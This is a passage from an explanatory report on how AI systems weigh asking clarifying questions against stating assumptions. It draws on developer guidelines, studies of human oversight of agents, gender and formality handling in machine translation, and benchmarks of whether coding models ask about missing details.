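The penalties for asking in these experiments were much smaller than the burden a question would place on a real user. On CondAmbigQA, a message carried no penalty until it reached a word limit, which in the main comparison was 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user. The penalty covered long questions but ignored the interruption itself, which probably accounts for most of the three minutes in the meeting example. On ADAPT, a question was worth asking if it raised the expected score by more than 0.05 percentage points. A developer who used REVOIR in a product would have to set a realistic penalty, and REVOIR would then presumably ask even less often.

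The method also looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful only together with a second one. On ADAPT, it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues haven't yet tested it with real users.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Developers can also give their models general rules for these decisions, as OpenAI does in its published Model Spec. In the October version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to look for the missing information in the context or through a search, and then to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. A model should usually attempt the task and mention what further information would help, but it should ask first if a mistake would be too serious or the request is too unclear to attempt. For trivial points, OpenAI preferred that the model state an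 assumption the user can correct.

This is close to the cost model, without the numbers. OpenAI's examples show how it expected models to apply it:

| Request | Response OpenAI wants | Type of response |
|---|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Lists colleges in Rochester, New York, and invites the user to say if they meant another Rochester | Flagged assumption |
| The roster of "the giants" | Asks which of three teams the user means, unless the model remembers that the user is a San Francisco Giants fan | Clarifying question, or a default based on context |
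| Translate Python into JavaScript, with only code as output | Writes the code, with a comment that it is for Node.js | Flagged assumption |
| Questions to ask "my nurse" before a procedure | Writes "your nurse" instead of "her" | Hedge |
| A Valentine's card for the user's husband | Asks about the tone and any special memories | Clarifying question |

The Rochester example fits the cost model well. Users know which Rochester they meant, so they will nearly always catch a wrong guess and lose a few seconds reading it. OpenAI counts asking the user as a violation here. The nurse example is even simpler, because the hedge has no downside.

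In the JavaScript example, the developer asked for only code, so a question would probably break whatever program receives the output. Node.js is a sensible guess because the translated function reads a file from disk and Node.js runs JavaScript outside a web browser. The model can flag this assumption and still follow the instruction only by using a code comment, which helps only if someone reads the code.

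The Giants example is harder to explain. A baseball fan who gets a football roster will notice immediately, just like someone who gets the wrong Rochester. One difference is that no team is an obvious favourite, so *p* is lower, and a roster is a long answer to get wrong. But the answer that OpenAI rejects gives the San Francisco roster without mentioning the other teams. OpenAI doesn't show an answer that flags the guess, and such an answer might well do better under the cost model.

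A default version of the Valentine's card would almost certainly not contain the right memories. OpenAI rejects a generic card addressed to "[Husband's Name]". A user might still have preferred a rough draft along with a question, and OpenAI's own advice to attempt the task seems to support that.

OpenAI has changed the Spec several times since then. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false premises (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). On October 29, 2026, it reorganised the whole document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, 2026). *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) mentions a new subsection on how models should use past conversations and memories to understand what the user wants.

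*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts and reports that a model that receives an ambiguous request should now cover every reading if it can, and otherwise ask for clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. This shifts the guidance somewhat from flagging assumptions towards offering alternatives, which makes sense when the answers are short.

The advice on memory is riskier. According to Mowshowitz, models should where possible use what they remember silently or naturally, without overgeneralising. A memory can raise *p* considerably, but a San Francisco fan may still want the football roster. If the model doesn't mention the memory, it is using a silent default, and a user who has forgotten sharing the information will find it hard to see where the guess came from. OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec",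 as KIberblick notes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) present tests that measure how well the models follow it.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action. Under the constitution, Claude should interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and consider standards the user hasn't stated. The constitution also covers a case the cost model leaves out, in which the person who could answer isn't in the conversation. If the company that built a product on Claude has given it ambiguous instructions, Claude should look for the best overall interpretation. It should generally raise the problem with the user only if there is good evidence that the company meant the user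 to see those instructions. The user can't say what the company intended, so asking would take time and probably produce no useful answer.

The constitution has more specific advice about long autonomous tasks, where waiting for a person can cause long delays. If an agent stops with a question at six in the evening and the user reads it at nine the next morning, the question takes three minutes of the user's time but delays the work by 15 hours. Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to avoid such delays, such as sending the question and continuing with other work, or making its choices clear and reversible. In the cost formula, a clear choice raises *d*, and a reversible one keeps *r* low. OpenAI's 2025 guidance likewise tells models to ask while carrying on with preliminary steps, when feasible.

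Both companies are more cautious about irreversible actions. Anthropic says a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. That follows from the formulas, since a flag can help avoid the whole loss before the action but is useless afterwards. OpenAI's examples of what can go wrong include a payment and a text meant for a user's spouse that goes to an ex. But OpenAI also told models not to wait for approval of steps that a request logically requires, and a model could misapply that rule to a missing fact. For example, a request to text Sam requires sending a text, but if the user has two contacts called Sam, the model still has to find out which one.

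Neither company gives its models figures for how much a question burdens the user or how much harm an error does. That is reasonable for general rules, because a mistake that wastes ten minutes in one product could be a disaster in another, but it means that whoever builds the product has to estimate those figures.

### Whether people notice flagged assumptions

Whether flagging an assumption is better than asking depends on *d*, the chance that a reader catches a flagged error, and people often skim. In the office example, flagging would take less time than asking if readers caught at least 79% of wrong assumptions. If they caught only 30%, flagging would take 8.72 minutes, almost three times as long as asking.

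*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of how well people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, the participants all worked at a large technology company and used the agent's existing display, a detailed log of its steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

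The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants found the most errors with a summary based on the task's specification, and they liked it best. A flowchart of the agent's process ranked last on both measures. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

The third study tested a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The results were mixed:

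| Outcome with the new interface | Effect size (Hedges' *g*) |
|---|---|
| Time to find errors | −0.65 (faster) |
| Accuracy in judging the agent's answer | 0.18 (no meaningful change) |
| Confidence in the agent when the participant missed an error | 0.85 (higher) |

Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. In terms of the cost model, the interface reduced checking time but didn't clearly increase *d*. The higher confidence is worrying because someone who feels sure of a wrong answer will probably rely on it more, which increases *L*.

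With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy. It also tested a whole interface on many kinds of errors, including misreading a web page. A single note about something the user already knows, placed next to the word it affects, should be easier to check, because a user who sees "I've assumed the main office" doesn't have to investigate anything. But the study gives no reason to expect people to catch most errors just because a system lists its assumptions.

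The formulas don't require that for small mistakes. A flag about the screen beats a silent default as long as readers catch more than one error in eight, because the flag takes only 12 seconds to read. For the office, a flag is a poor substitute for a question unless readers are unusually careful. Ten such flags would also take two minutes to read, and people who skim them will probably catch a smaller share of the errors. An assistant that has made ten assumptions should therefore not flag the ones that are almost certainly right, and should ask a question about the office that the user has to answer.

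## Translation: gender, formality and other facts that grammar demands

A translation app makes assumptions in almost every paragraph, often in a language its user can't read. Someone who writes an email in English and sends the German translation without being able to read it won't notice that it refers to the lawyer as a man. In the cost model, *d*, the chance that the user catches a wrong assumption, is then close to zero unless the app points out the assumption in the user's own language.

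Which facts are missing depends on the pair of languages. Four kinds come up again and again:

| Missing fact | Source | Possible translations |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | English "I'm tired" | Spanish *Estoy cansado* (a man) or *Estoy cansada* (a woman) |
| Formality | English "Can you help me?" | German *Kannst du mir helfen?* (familiar) or *Können Sie mir helfen?* (formal) |
| Number | Japanese *Hon o kaimashita* | English "I bought a book" or "I bought some books" |
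| Kinship | English "my brother" | Mandarin *gēge* (older) or *dìdi* (younger) |

Most of the research concerns gender. Formality works differently enough to need separate treatment. The writer of a text nearly always knows the facts about number and kinship that a translation requires, so asking takes little effort if the writer is the one using the app.

### What systems assume about gender

In *ConGA*, Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026) measured how two systems assign gender when translating English into Italian. A linguist used the context to tag English words that referred to people as masculine (M), feminine (F) or ambiguous (A). Each tag also had a number for the person, so two mentions of the same ambiguous person would both be A1. In the Italian translations, the linguist tagged only words whose form shows a gender. *Reattive* ("reactive", feminine plural) gets an F, but *sensibili*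 ("sensitive") is the same for men and women and gets no tag. Of the 1,559 English tags, 909 were ambiguous.

The systems were mBART, an older multilingual translation model, and TowerInstruct-7B, a small language model tuned for translation. The researchers matched people across the two languages by their numbers:

| What happened to a person in the English text | TowerInstruct-7B | mBART |
|---|---|---|
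| Ambiguous, became masculine | 215 | 221 |
| Ambiguous, became feminine | 35 | 29 |
| Feminine, became masculine | 8 | 25 |
| Masculine, became feminine | 0 | 2 |
| Gender kept correctly | 277 | 253 |
| No matching gendered word in Italian | 488 | 493 |

When the systems gave an ambiguous person a gender, they chose the masculine 86% and 88% of the time. Rescigno and colleagues treat this imbalance as the sign of bias, but they don't call any individual choice an error, because the Italian sentence is acceptable either way. Among the English tags whose gender was clear, 45% were feminine. If the ambiguous people had a similar gender split, a masculine default would be wrong almost half the time.

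The count includes some choices that many Italians would defend. In one sentence, unnamed people "were completely convinced of his guilt", and both systems wrote *convinti*, the masculine plural that standard Italian also uses for mixed groups. Rescigno and colleagues tag such words as masculine on principle. TowerInstruct's translation of "you're still dry, you're just being nice" is harder to defend because it described the same person with *asciutta* (feminine) and *bravo* (masculine), and one of those words is wrong whatever the person's gender.

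The last row of the table shows that for nearly half of the 1,023 people, the Italian had no matching gendered word, often because Italian drops subject pronouns. A system should therefore draft the translation before considering someone's gender, since the wording may not depend on it.

In translation into English, the difficulty is usually a single pronoun. *Translate With Care* tests this with 3,950 short examples in six languages that don't distinguish "he" from "she", including Finnish, Turkish and Persian. One Finnish example introduces a Muslim king and a Christian queen, then describes *hän* ("he" or "she") as helpful and kind. Where a stereotype could influence the choice, all the systems tested used "he" more often than "she". In sentences about leadership and professional success, GPT-4 and Google Translate used "he" four to six times as often. The GPT-4 version dates from June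 2023, so current models may behave differently.

That version of GPT-4 scored 89.3% on sentences where the context made the pronoun's gender clear, such as one in which Isabella loves sports, Ali loves music, and "he or she" wants to be a professional athlete. But its overall score was only 36.0%, because it almost never left the gender open when the context didn't make it clear.

The benchmark's preferred translation for the king and queen is "One is helpful and kind." It avoids "they" because the word can be plural, and "They are helpful and kind" would praise both monarchs. The paper acknowledges that "one" can sound less natural. "One of them" would be better English and just as neutral. A version of mBART trained for the paper to use "one" scored 87.6% on the benchmark's test, but its translations of ordinary text got slightly worse in all six languages.

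Names are an unreliable guide to a person's gender. Saunders and Olsen (2023), in *Gender, names and other mysteries*, mention the actor Taylor Lautner, whose wife is also called Taylor Lautner. For "Taylor is an engineer", a German translator has to choose between *Ingenieur*, *Ingenieurin* and a less common inclusive form such as *Ingenieur\*in*. A pronoun may not settle the question either. In "The nurse finished his work", "his" probably refers to the nurse, but it could refer to the technician if the previous sentence were "The technician left early."

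The problem is common. Saunders and Olsen's figures imply that about a third of the lines in a set of English and French film subtitles contained a person's name, while 15% contained a pronoun such as "he" or "her". They cite other researchers who think that translation systems should guess gender from names when there is no better clue. A name can raise *p*, the chance that the guess is right. But most of the mistakes will affect people whose names don't fit English-speaking conventions, and a system can get the same person wrong every time even if it is right about most users.

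### Offering every version

Until 2018, Google Translate rendered the Turkish for "he or she is a doctor" as "he is a doctor" and the same sentence about a nurse as "she is a nurse". That year, Google began showing a feminine and a masculine translation side by side for some inputs. Two versions are enough when only one person's gender is ambiguous, but in "The secretary was angry with the boss", both people's genders are. A system that offers one all-masculine and one all-feminine version can't describe a male secretary who was angry with a female boss.

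Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, solved this at Apple with a method that treats each person separately. It prepares training data in four steps:

1. A language model labels the people in the English sentence as masculine, feminine or ambiguous. Here, both the secretary and the boss are ambiguous. In "She is a boss", the boss is feminine, so the sentence needs only one translation.
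2. The method takes an existing Spanish translation and produces an all-masculine and an all-feminine version of it. In the main variant, a translation model searches only among versions that differ in their gendered forms, so that the wording and politeness stay the same.
3. It merges the two versions and writes both forms wherever they differ: (*El secretario* / *La secretaria*) *estaba* (*enojado* / *enojada*) *con* (*el jefe* / *la jefa*).
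4. A second language model links each pair of forms to a person in the English sentence. The first two pairs belong to the secretary and the third to the boss.

The links in the last step keep the grammar correct. A sentence with *n* people of ambiguous gender has 2ⁿ valid translations, so two people give four. But a sentence can have more pairs of forms than people. The three pairs above allow 2³ = 8 combinations, and half of them are ungrammatical, such as *El secretario estaba enojada*, where a masculine noun has a feminine adjective. Once the first two pairs are linked, choosing "feminine" for the secretary changes both, and only the four valid sentences remain.

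One sentence with paired forms contains every valid translation, so nobody has to generate or read them all separately. The user makes one choice per person, which means four choices for four people instead of a list of 16 sentences.

Running all these steps for every request would be slow. Garg and colleagues instead ran them on a large collection of translated texts and trained an ordinary translation model to write the paired forms itself. To teach it the links, they added a term to the usual training loss:

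loss = translation loss − (λ/*k*) Σ log *P*(*mᵢ*, *aᵢ*)

Here *k* is the number of pairs and *aᵢ* is the English word for the person who controls pair *i*. *P*(*mᵢ*, *aᵢ*) is the share of attention that one part of the network gives to that word at *mᵢ*, the point between the two forms of the pair. The loss falls as the model attends more to the right person, and λ sets the weight of this effect. In use, the English word that gets the most attention becomes the link.

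The finished model was good at detecting when to offer a choice. For Spanish, 94.3% of the sentences where it offered alternatives needed them, and it offered them for 92.0% of the sentences that needed them. Russian was the hardest of the six languages, with 80.7% and 77.2% on the same two measures. The model linked at least 91% of pairs to the right person in every language. Its general translation quality stayed the same or fell by up to 0.7 points on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the wording matches a reference translation.

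The pairs themselves were less accurate. For Spanish, 62.4% matched those in the reference. Some of the shortfall probably comes from translations that were correct but worded differently, because 88.1% matched when the researchers supplied the reference translation and had the method add only the pairs.

Apple's *Improving How Machine Translations Handle Grammatical Gender Ambiguity* explains that Apple added the method to its Translate app with iOS 17, for translation from English into Spanish, French and Portuguese. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 26, the app uses the gender-neutral form of a word when nobody has specified a gender, and the user can tap the word to choose a feminine or masculine form instead. This combination suits users who don't know the person's gender as well as those who do. It works only if the language has a neutral form, which research on paired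 forms alone doesn't supply.

Google Translate still shows separate feminine and masculine translations. In several languages it does this only for single words, and in fewer languages it also does it for short phrases and sentences. A message tells the user that the translations are gender-specific, and they are listed alphabetically by label, so in English "feminine" comes first. If Google Translate has only one version, it can show the message "Gender-specific translations are limited". The user then learns that another version may exist, though not what it is, instead of getting one gender by default without notice.

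### Neutral wording and paired forms

A hedge is often painless in English, as with "your nurse" in OpenAI's example. In Polish, nouns, adjectives and past-tense verbs all show gender, so leaving it open takes more work. Wróblewska and Żuk (2025), in *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, collected Polish texts that used masculine forms for everyone, which annotators had rewritten to include women. The annotators had several ways of doing this:

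| Method | Polish example | English meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine form for everyone (the original) | *szli* | they walked |
| Both forms in full | *szli i szły* | they (men) and they (women) walked |
| Slash | *szli/szły* | the same |
| Star | *sz\*li/ły* | the same |
| Impersonal verb | *powiedziano* | it was said |
| Collective noun | *kadra* | staff |

Nearly 78% of the changes used paired forms, written in full or with a slash or star. The rest were neutral expressions or plain feminine forms.

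Paired forms keep most of the meaning but make the text longer. *Szli i szły* has 11 characters where *szli* has four, and any accompanying adjectives and pronouns may need doubling too. The star brings the verb down to eight characters, but it is hard to read aloud. Writing out both forms also adds information, because *szli i szły* suggests a group of men and women, while the English "they walked" could describe five men. For one person of unknown gender, joining the forms with "or" or a slash avoids this.

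Neutral expressions are shorter but can lose information. *Powiedziano* leaves out who spoke, which matters in the minutes of a meeting, and *kadra* turns several people into a body of staff. Some neutral words, such as *osoba* ("person"), lose no information. *Osoba* is grammatically feminine but can refer to anyone, so a checker that only looks at grammatical gender would wrongly report it as a commitment. Speakers may also use a masculine noun for a woman. Ursula von der Leyen can be called *niemiecka polityk*, with a feminine adjective and a masculine noun for "politician". Wróblewska and Żuk left out forms for non-binary people because Polish has no settled ones yet.

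Asking small open models to write this way had almost no effect. Bielik-11B, a Polish model, scored 0.5 out of 100 for matching the annotators' changes, and 3.1 with detailed guidelines in its prompt. After training on the rewritten texts, it scored 68.7. The test is strict because any other change to the text lowers the score. A stronger model might well follow the guidelines without training. The training helped less with translation from English into Polish. On EU legal texts, the trained model's best BLEU score was 34.3, while the untrained model reached 43.0 with guidelines and examples in its prompt.

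BLEU is a poor guide here because it rewards a translation for using the reference's words. If the reference has *szli i szły*, a translation with a good neutral phrase loses points. Human raters gave the translations with the highest BLEU 4.1 out of 5 for completeness and those with the lowest 1.3. For inclusive language, the ratings were much closer, at 4.2 and 3.6, so a developer who watched only BLEU would hardly notice whether a system had stopped assuming that everyone was a man.

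Quality estimation models, which score a translation by comparing it with the source rather than a reference, have a related problem. Developers use them to compare systems and filter training data. *FairQE* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that if the source leaves a person's gender open, the feminine, masculine and neutral translations should get the same score unless the context justifies a difference. Existing models break this rule. COMETKiwi 23 XL gave French feminine translations about 90% of the score of the masculine ones. Most of the gaps were smaller, often 2% or less, but even a small gap matters when a developer always keeps the higher-scoring of two translations that differ only in gender. If the model consistently scores the masculine higher, the developer will discard the feminine version every time.

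Jang and colleagues' system writes the missing versions and scores all of them with an existing model. The bias, *b*, is the highest score minus the lowest. A language model then gives the translation a second score, with instructions to treat unexplained differences as bias. For ambiguous sources, the weight of the second score is

*w* = 5*b* / (1 + 5*b*)

Suppose the masculine version scores 0.86, the feminine 0.82 and the neutral 0.80. Then *b* is 0.06 and *w* is about 0.23, so the result is about 23% the language model's score and 77% the original score. If all the versions score the same, the original score does not change.

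With the model COMETKiwi 22, this raised the ratio of feminine to masculine scores in Spanish from 0.983 to 0.995. The ratio of neutral to gendered scores barely changed, going from 0.9689 to 0.9693. With another model, MetricX 24 L, the neutral ratio rose from 0.981 to 0.995. The rule seems right for the nurse in the clinic's message, because the masculine and feminine translations are equally faithful. It is less clearly right for neutral wording, because *powiedziano* might deserve a lower score for dropping the speaker. An evaluator has to distinguish that loss from a dislike of unusual phrasing.

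### Asking: DeepL's Clarify

In March 2025, the German translation company DeepL launched Clarify, a feature that asks users about ambiguities in their text. It launched for Pro subscribers translating between English and German on DeepL's website. The questions cover words with several meanings, gender, names, numbers, idioms, cultural references, abbreviations and specialised terms, according to The Star's *DeepL announces interactive translation feature to 'clarify' context*. After the user replies, Clarify adjusts the translation, including the grammar around the changed word.

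DeepL's *Context matters! Introducing Clarify, your on-demand translation expert* gives two examples. An American who writes "03/04/2025" most likely means March 4, but a German reader would probably take it as April 3. Copying the date unchanged would change its meaning for most readers, so Clarify asks which date the user means. The other example is "lawyer", for which German has a masculine word, a feminine word and some terms that leave the gender open. Clarify lets the user choose among them, so someone who doesn't know the lawyer's gender can pick a term that leaves it open.

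The date shows why asking can be worthwhile in translation even when the default is usually right. Answering a one-click question next to the text takes far less time than the three minutes assumed for the meeting with Priya.

In DeepL's *How we made Clarify*, three of the people who built the tool explain why it asks users questions. Users' edits to their translations showed DeepL that the system was guessing wrong. Danielle Saunders, who had earlier written about the two Taylor Lautners, says the field had sidestepped ambiguity because developers could not know what the user wanted. The designer, Freddie Sukprasong, adds that users had complained about gender, and that pointing out an assumption turns a possible bias into something helpful. DeepL's *Welcome to the era of interactive AI* (2025) argues more broadly that people think more actively and trust the result more when a system asks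 for their input.

The team also worried about asking too many questions. Showing every question after translating the whole text would have been easiest to build, but they thought users with long documents would dislike it. Instead, they grouped related questions so that a user doesn't have to say repeatedly whether the same lawyer is a man or a woman. They also cut the wait for questions from 20 seconds in the first prototype to about two. Both changes reduce *c*, the burden of a question on the user, which matters as much as choosing the right questions.

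DeepL's accounts of Clarify include no measurements of whether it works, such as how many of its questions users needed, how many ambiguities it missed, or whether translations became more accurate. The only evidence is a customer's praise and the team's impression that users feel more confident. That confidence may be misplaced. Simon Lenz, one of the engineers, says that seeing Clarify's questions lets him be confident that no ambiguities remain, but Clarify doesn't ask about ambiguities it has missed, so users can't tell whether any remain. Lenz makes a better argument for the feature when he says it points out gender problems he wouldn't have thought of, even though German is his first language.

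It is also unclear whether Clarify is still available. DeepL used to list it among its translator's features, but its more recent list leaves it out while still including formality and alternatives.

### Formality

The English sentence "Can you send me the file?" doesn't show whether a German translation should address the recipient as *du* or *Sie*. Neutral phrasing rarely helps. "Is it possible to send the file?" avoids the choice but sounds distant to a friend, and a whole letter of such sentences would sound evasive. Showing both versions works for a sentence but is tedious for a letter, where every "you" and "your" and many of the verbs would differ.

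On the other hand, users usually know whether they are writing to a friend or a customer, though they may not know whether the nurse on duty is a man. One choice of formality also covers a whole letter to one person, whereas each new person in the text can raise a new question about gender. Formality therefore suits a setting that the user chooses once, before the translation starts.

DeepL has such a setting for choosing between formal and informal tone, though not for every language it translates. When a program sends the text, its developer can choose the value in advance. DeepL's *Clarify* presents this choice as separate from Clarify's questions, although its makers say that some of the example questions they collected were also about formality.

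Google has moved towards offering alternative translations with explanations. *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates* (Sheets, 2026) announced in February 2026 that Google Translate would offer different phrasings with tips on when to use each, from informal hangouts to professional meetings. Users can tap "understand" for an explanation or "ask" to describe their situation. The feature came first to the app in the United States and India. Before the release, PhoneArena's *This Google Translate upgrade could make languages way less awkward* reported that users would be able to choose a casual or formal tone and specify whether they were speaking to a man or a woman. Explanations matter more for formality than for gender, because an English speaker may know who the recipient is without knowing whether Germans in that relationship say *du*. In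 that case, "Are you writing to a colleague or a customer?" is a better question than "Formal or informal?"

If a system has to pick a default, the better choice depends on how much harm each mistake would do as well as on which form is likelier. Suppose that 60% of an office's messages go to people who expect *du*. Using *Sie* with them sounds stiff, a harm we can score as 1, but using *du* with someone who expects *Sie*, such as a customer, may cause offence, which we can score as 5. The expected harm is 0.4 × 5 = 2 for defaulting to *du* and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for defaulting to *Sie*, so *Sie* is the better default. These numbers are invented, and *du* would probably be the better default in a chat app for teenagers.

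The formal pronoun can also help a translator who doesn't know whether an English "you" refers to one customer or a whole department, because it leaves the number open. German has *du* for one familiar person and *ihr* for several, but *Sie* covers any number of people. French *vous* is even broader and is wrong only for one person whom the writer addresses familiarly.

But a single setting for a whole document would get one form wrong in a transcript where a manager says *du* to a colleague and *Sie* to a visitor. A setting can also carry over from one letter to the next without the user noticing. To guard against this, a system could show the current setting beside the translation, in the user's language, and ask about it only when the text suggests a change, such as when a letter begins "Dear Professor Schmidt" but the setting is informal.

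## Code: unstated requirements

A formality setting lets a user change the tone of a translation without rewriting it. Code can offer the same convenience through parameters, which are values a user sets when running a function, but they suit only some of the choices that a request leaves open. Suppose a user gives a coding assistant a list of customer records and writes, "Remove duplicate customers from this list." In the earlier version of this example, the user at least said that duplicates share an email address. Here, any program has to settle three things:

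| What the program must settle | Some plausible answers | Response |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a duplicate | Same email address, same name and postal address, or same customer number | Ask, if the answers give different results for this list |
| Which record survives | The earliest, the latest, the most complete, or a merged record | Add a parameter and state its default |
| Whether to overwrite the original | Change the list itself, or return a new one | Return a new list and say so in a comment |

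It is worth asking the user what counts as a duplicate in a customer list, because only the user knows the customers. A couple may share an email address, and one person may have two. But the assistant should try the plausible rules on the list before it asks. If matching by email and matching by name and postal address remove the same 40 records, the choice makes no difference. If the second rule removes 12 more, the assistant can show a few of those with the records they match and ask whether they belong to the same people.

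Which record to keep works well as a parameter, because the user may want the oldest today and the newest next month. Whether to overwrite the original list needs only a comment. Returning a new list is the safer default, because the user can still replace the original with it but may not be able to recover an original that was overwritten.

The Python library pandas does this job with `drop_duplicates`, which has a parameter for each of the three decisions. By default, it compares every column, keeps the first match and leaves the original unchanged. The last two defaults are sensible here, but the first would miss a customer who appears twice with different phone numbers. An AI system may therefore still need to ask about a decision even when a parameter covers it.

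If the user replies that duplicates share an email address, the assistant could write this:

```python
def remove_duplicates(customers, keep="first"):
    # Returns a new list and leaves the original unchanged.
    # Keeps every customer who has no email address.
    ordered = customers if keep == "first" else customers[::-1]
    seen, result = set(), []
    for customer in ordered:
        email = customer["email"]
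        if not email or email not in seen:
            result.append(customer)
            seen.add(email)
    return result if keep == "first" else result[::-1]
```

The second comment covers how to handle customers with a blank email address, which is easy to overlook. A simpler program would treat them all as duplicates of one another and keep only one. Even this version has an unstated default, since it counts Ana@example.com and ana@example.com as two customers.

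### What happens when models guess

*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) examined 180 short programs that language models had written from vague requests, and found an average of 3.8 unstated assumptions in each. An assumption counted if it appeared in the code but not in the request, and a different choice would have fit the request equally well. For example, one request was to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The program returned the numbers' positions instead of the numbers themselves, and an empty list if no pair existed.

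The average of 3.8 assumptions includes choices of algorithm, which often affect only speed, so a typical user would care about fewer. Some rare assumptions matter a great deal, though. Only 3% of the tasks involved an assumption about security, but one program protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can easily break. Testing whether users can log in would not reveal this weakness.

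*Clarity Is Not Assumed* measured how much vague wording affects the code that models write. It used 1,304 short Python tasks, each with a clear version and four ambiguous ones. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the ambiguous versions by adding a word with two meanings, an unclear grammatical reference or an ambiguous phrase, or by leaving out a detail. People checked about a quarter of them. Six models, released between March 2023 and January 2025, wrote five programs for every version.

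One task asked for a function that removes "duplicate occurrences" from a list of integers. Given 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, one reasonable program returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and another returns 1, 3, 5, because it drops every number that appears more than once. On a customer list, the second program would delete both records of any customer who had two.

Ambiguity lowered the share of programs that passed their tests by an average of 7.2 percentage points. GPT-4 accounts for about half of that drop, and without it the average is about 4.2 points. On the tasks from BigCodeBench, GPT-4 lost between 27 and 32 points whatever the type of ambiguity, while no other model lost much more than 10. Something besides ambiguity, such as the format of its answers, may have contributed. Some of the failed programs followed another reasonable reading of the task, but the tests accept only the original meaning.

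The ambiguous versions also made the results less predictable. The researchers compared pairs of programs that a model had written from the same request and counted how often their test results differed. On tasks drawn from HumanEval+, that rate rose from 14% to 28% for GPT-4 and from 6% to 22% for Qwen-2.5-Coder. A user who makes the same vague request twice may therefore get two different customer lists. Most pairs still agreed, which fits the evidence that a model's samples often share a default.

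### Whether coding models ask

*Ambig-SWE*, first posted in February 2025 and accepted for the 2026 ICLR conference, tested agents on larger jobs. It used the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, all from Python projects. GPT-4o condensed each issue's description into a short summary that kept the technical terms but left out the details an agent would need. The agents worked from the full description, from the summary alone, or from the summary with a simulated user they could question. The simulated user, also GPT-4o, was given the full description and told which files needed changes, and it told the agent when it didn't have an answer.

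The researchers divided the problem into three skills: detecting that something is missing, asking useful questions, and using the answers. To test detection, they gave each agent either a full description or a summary and let it decide whether to ask questions. With a mild prompt, they told the agent to ask if anything was unclear, and with a strong one, they told it that its success depended on having all the details.

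| Model | Asked about summaries, mild prompt | Asked about full descriptions, mild prompt | Asked about summaries, strong prompt | Asked about full descriptions, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
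| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, asked about most of the summaries and almost none of the full descriptions. The strong prompt made Llama ask about almost everything, but it made DeepSeek ask less. Real gaps are probably harder to notice than these, because people who write incomplete issues tend to include an error message or a piece of code, and GPT-4o had removed most of those.

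When the agents did ask, more questions didn't necessarily bring more information. Qwen 3 Coder, which asked only after the researchers added a compulsory question stage, averaged 6.0 questions per issue, and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 4.0. They learned nearly the same amount (0.179 and 0.171), measured by how far the answers changed the meaning of the task description. The Claude Sonnet models usually read the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Llama's questions were often too general to help, such as whether any workarounds existed.

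Finally, the researchers required every agent to ask questions and measured how well it used the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full descriptions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek 59% and Llama 54%. Haiku is much weaker at coding than Sonnet 3.5, so the ability to use answers seems partly separate from coding ability. *Ask or Assume?* later brought Claude Sonnet 4.5 closer to its performance with full descriptions by having a second agent detect missing information.

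*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), on which the same group later tested CONTRA, looked at smaller gaps in smaller programs. Two doctoral students took 419 programming-contest problems and deleted one to three details from each, without adding anything. The model had up to six turns, and on each it had to either write the program or ask exactly one question. If the question matched a deleted detail, the model got the answer. If not, it was told that nothing was ambiguous there.

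The benchmark sorts the gaps into ten types: terminology, behaviour, edge cases, indices and ranges, ordering, output format, comparison rules, units, the contents of collections, and numerical precision. Terminology and output format are the most common. The duplicate-customers request would fit several of these types. One of the benchmark's sample questions is whether an operation should change the original object or return a new one.

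The problems had an average of 1.65 gaps each, but most models asked fewer questions than that:

| Model | Questions per problem | Solved with gaps | Solved with full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 38.2% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 0.24 | 34.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 29.8% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 39.1% | 50.0% |
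| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 27.7% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 0.70 | 41.1% | 52.5% |

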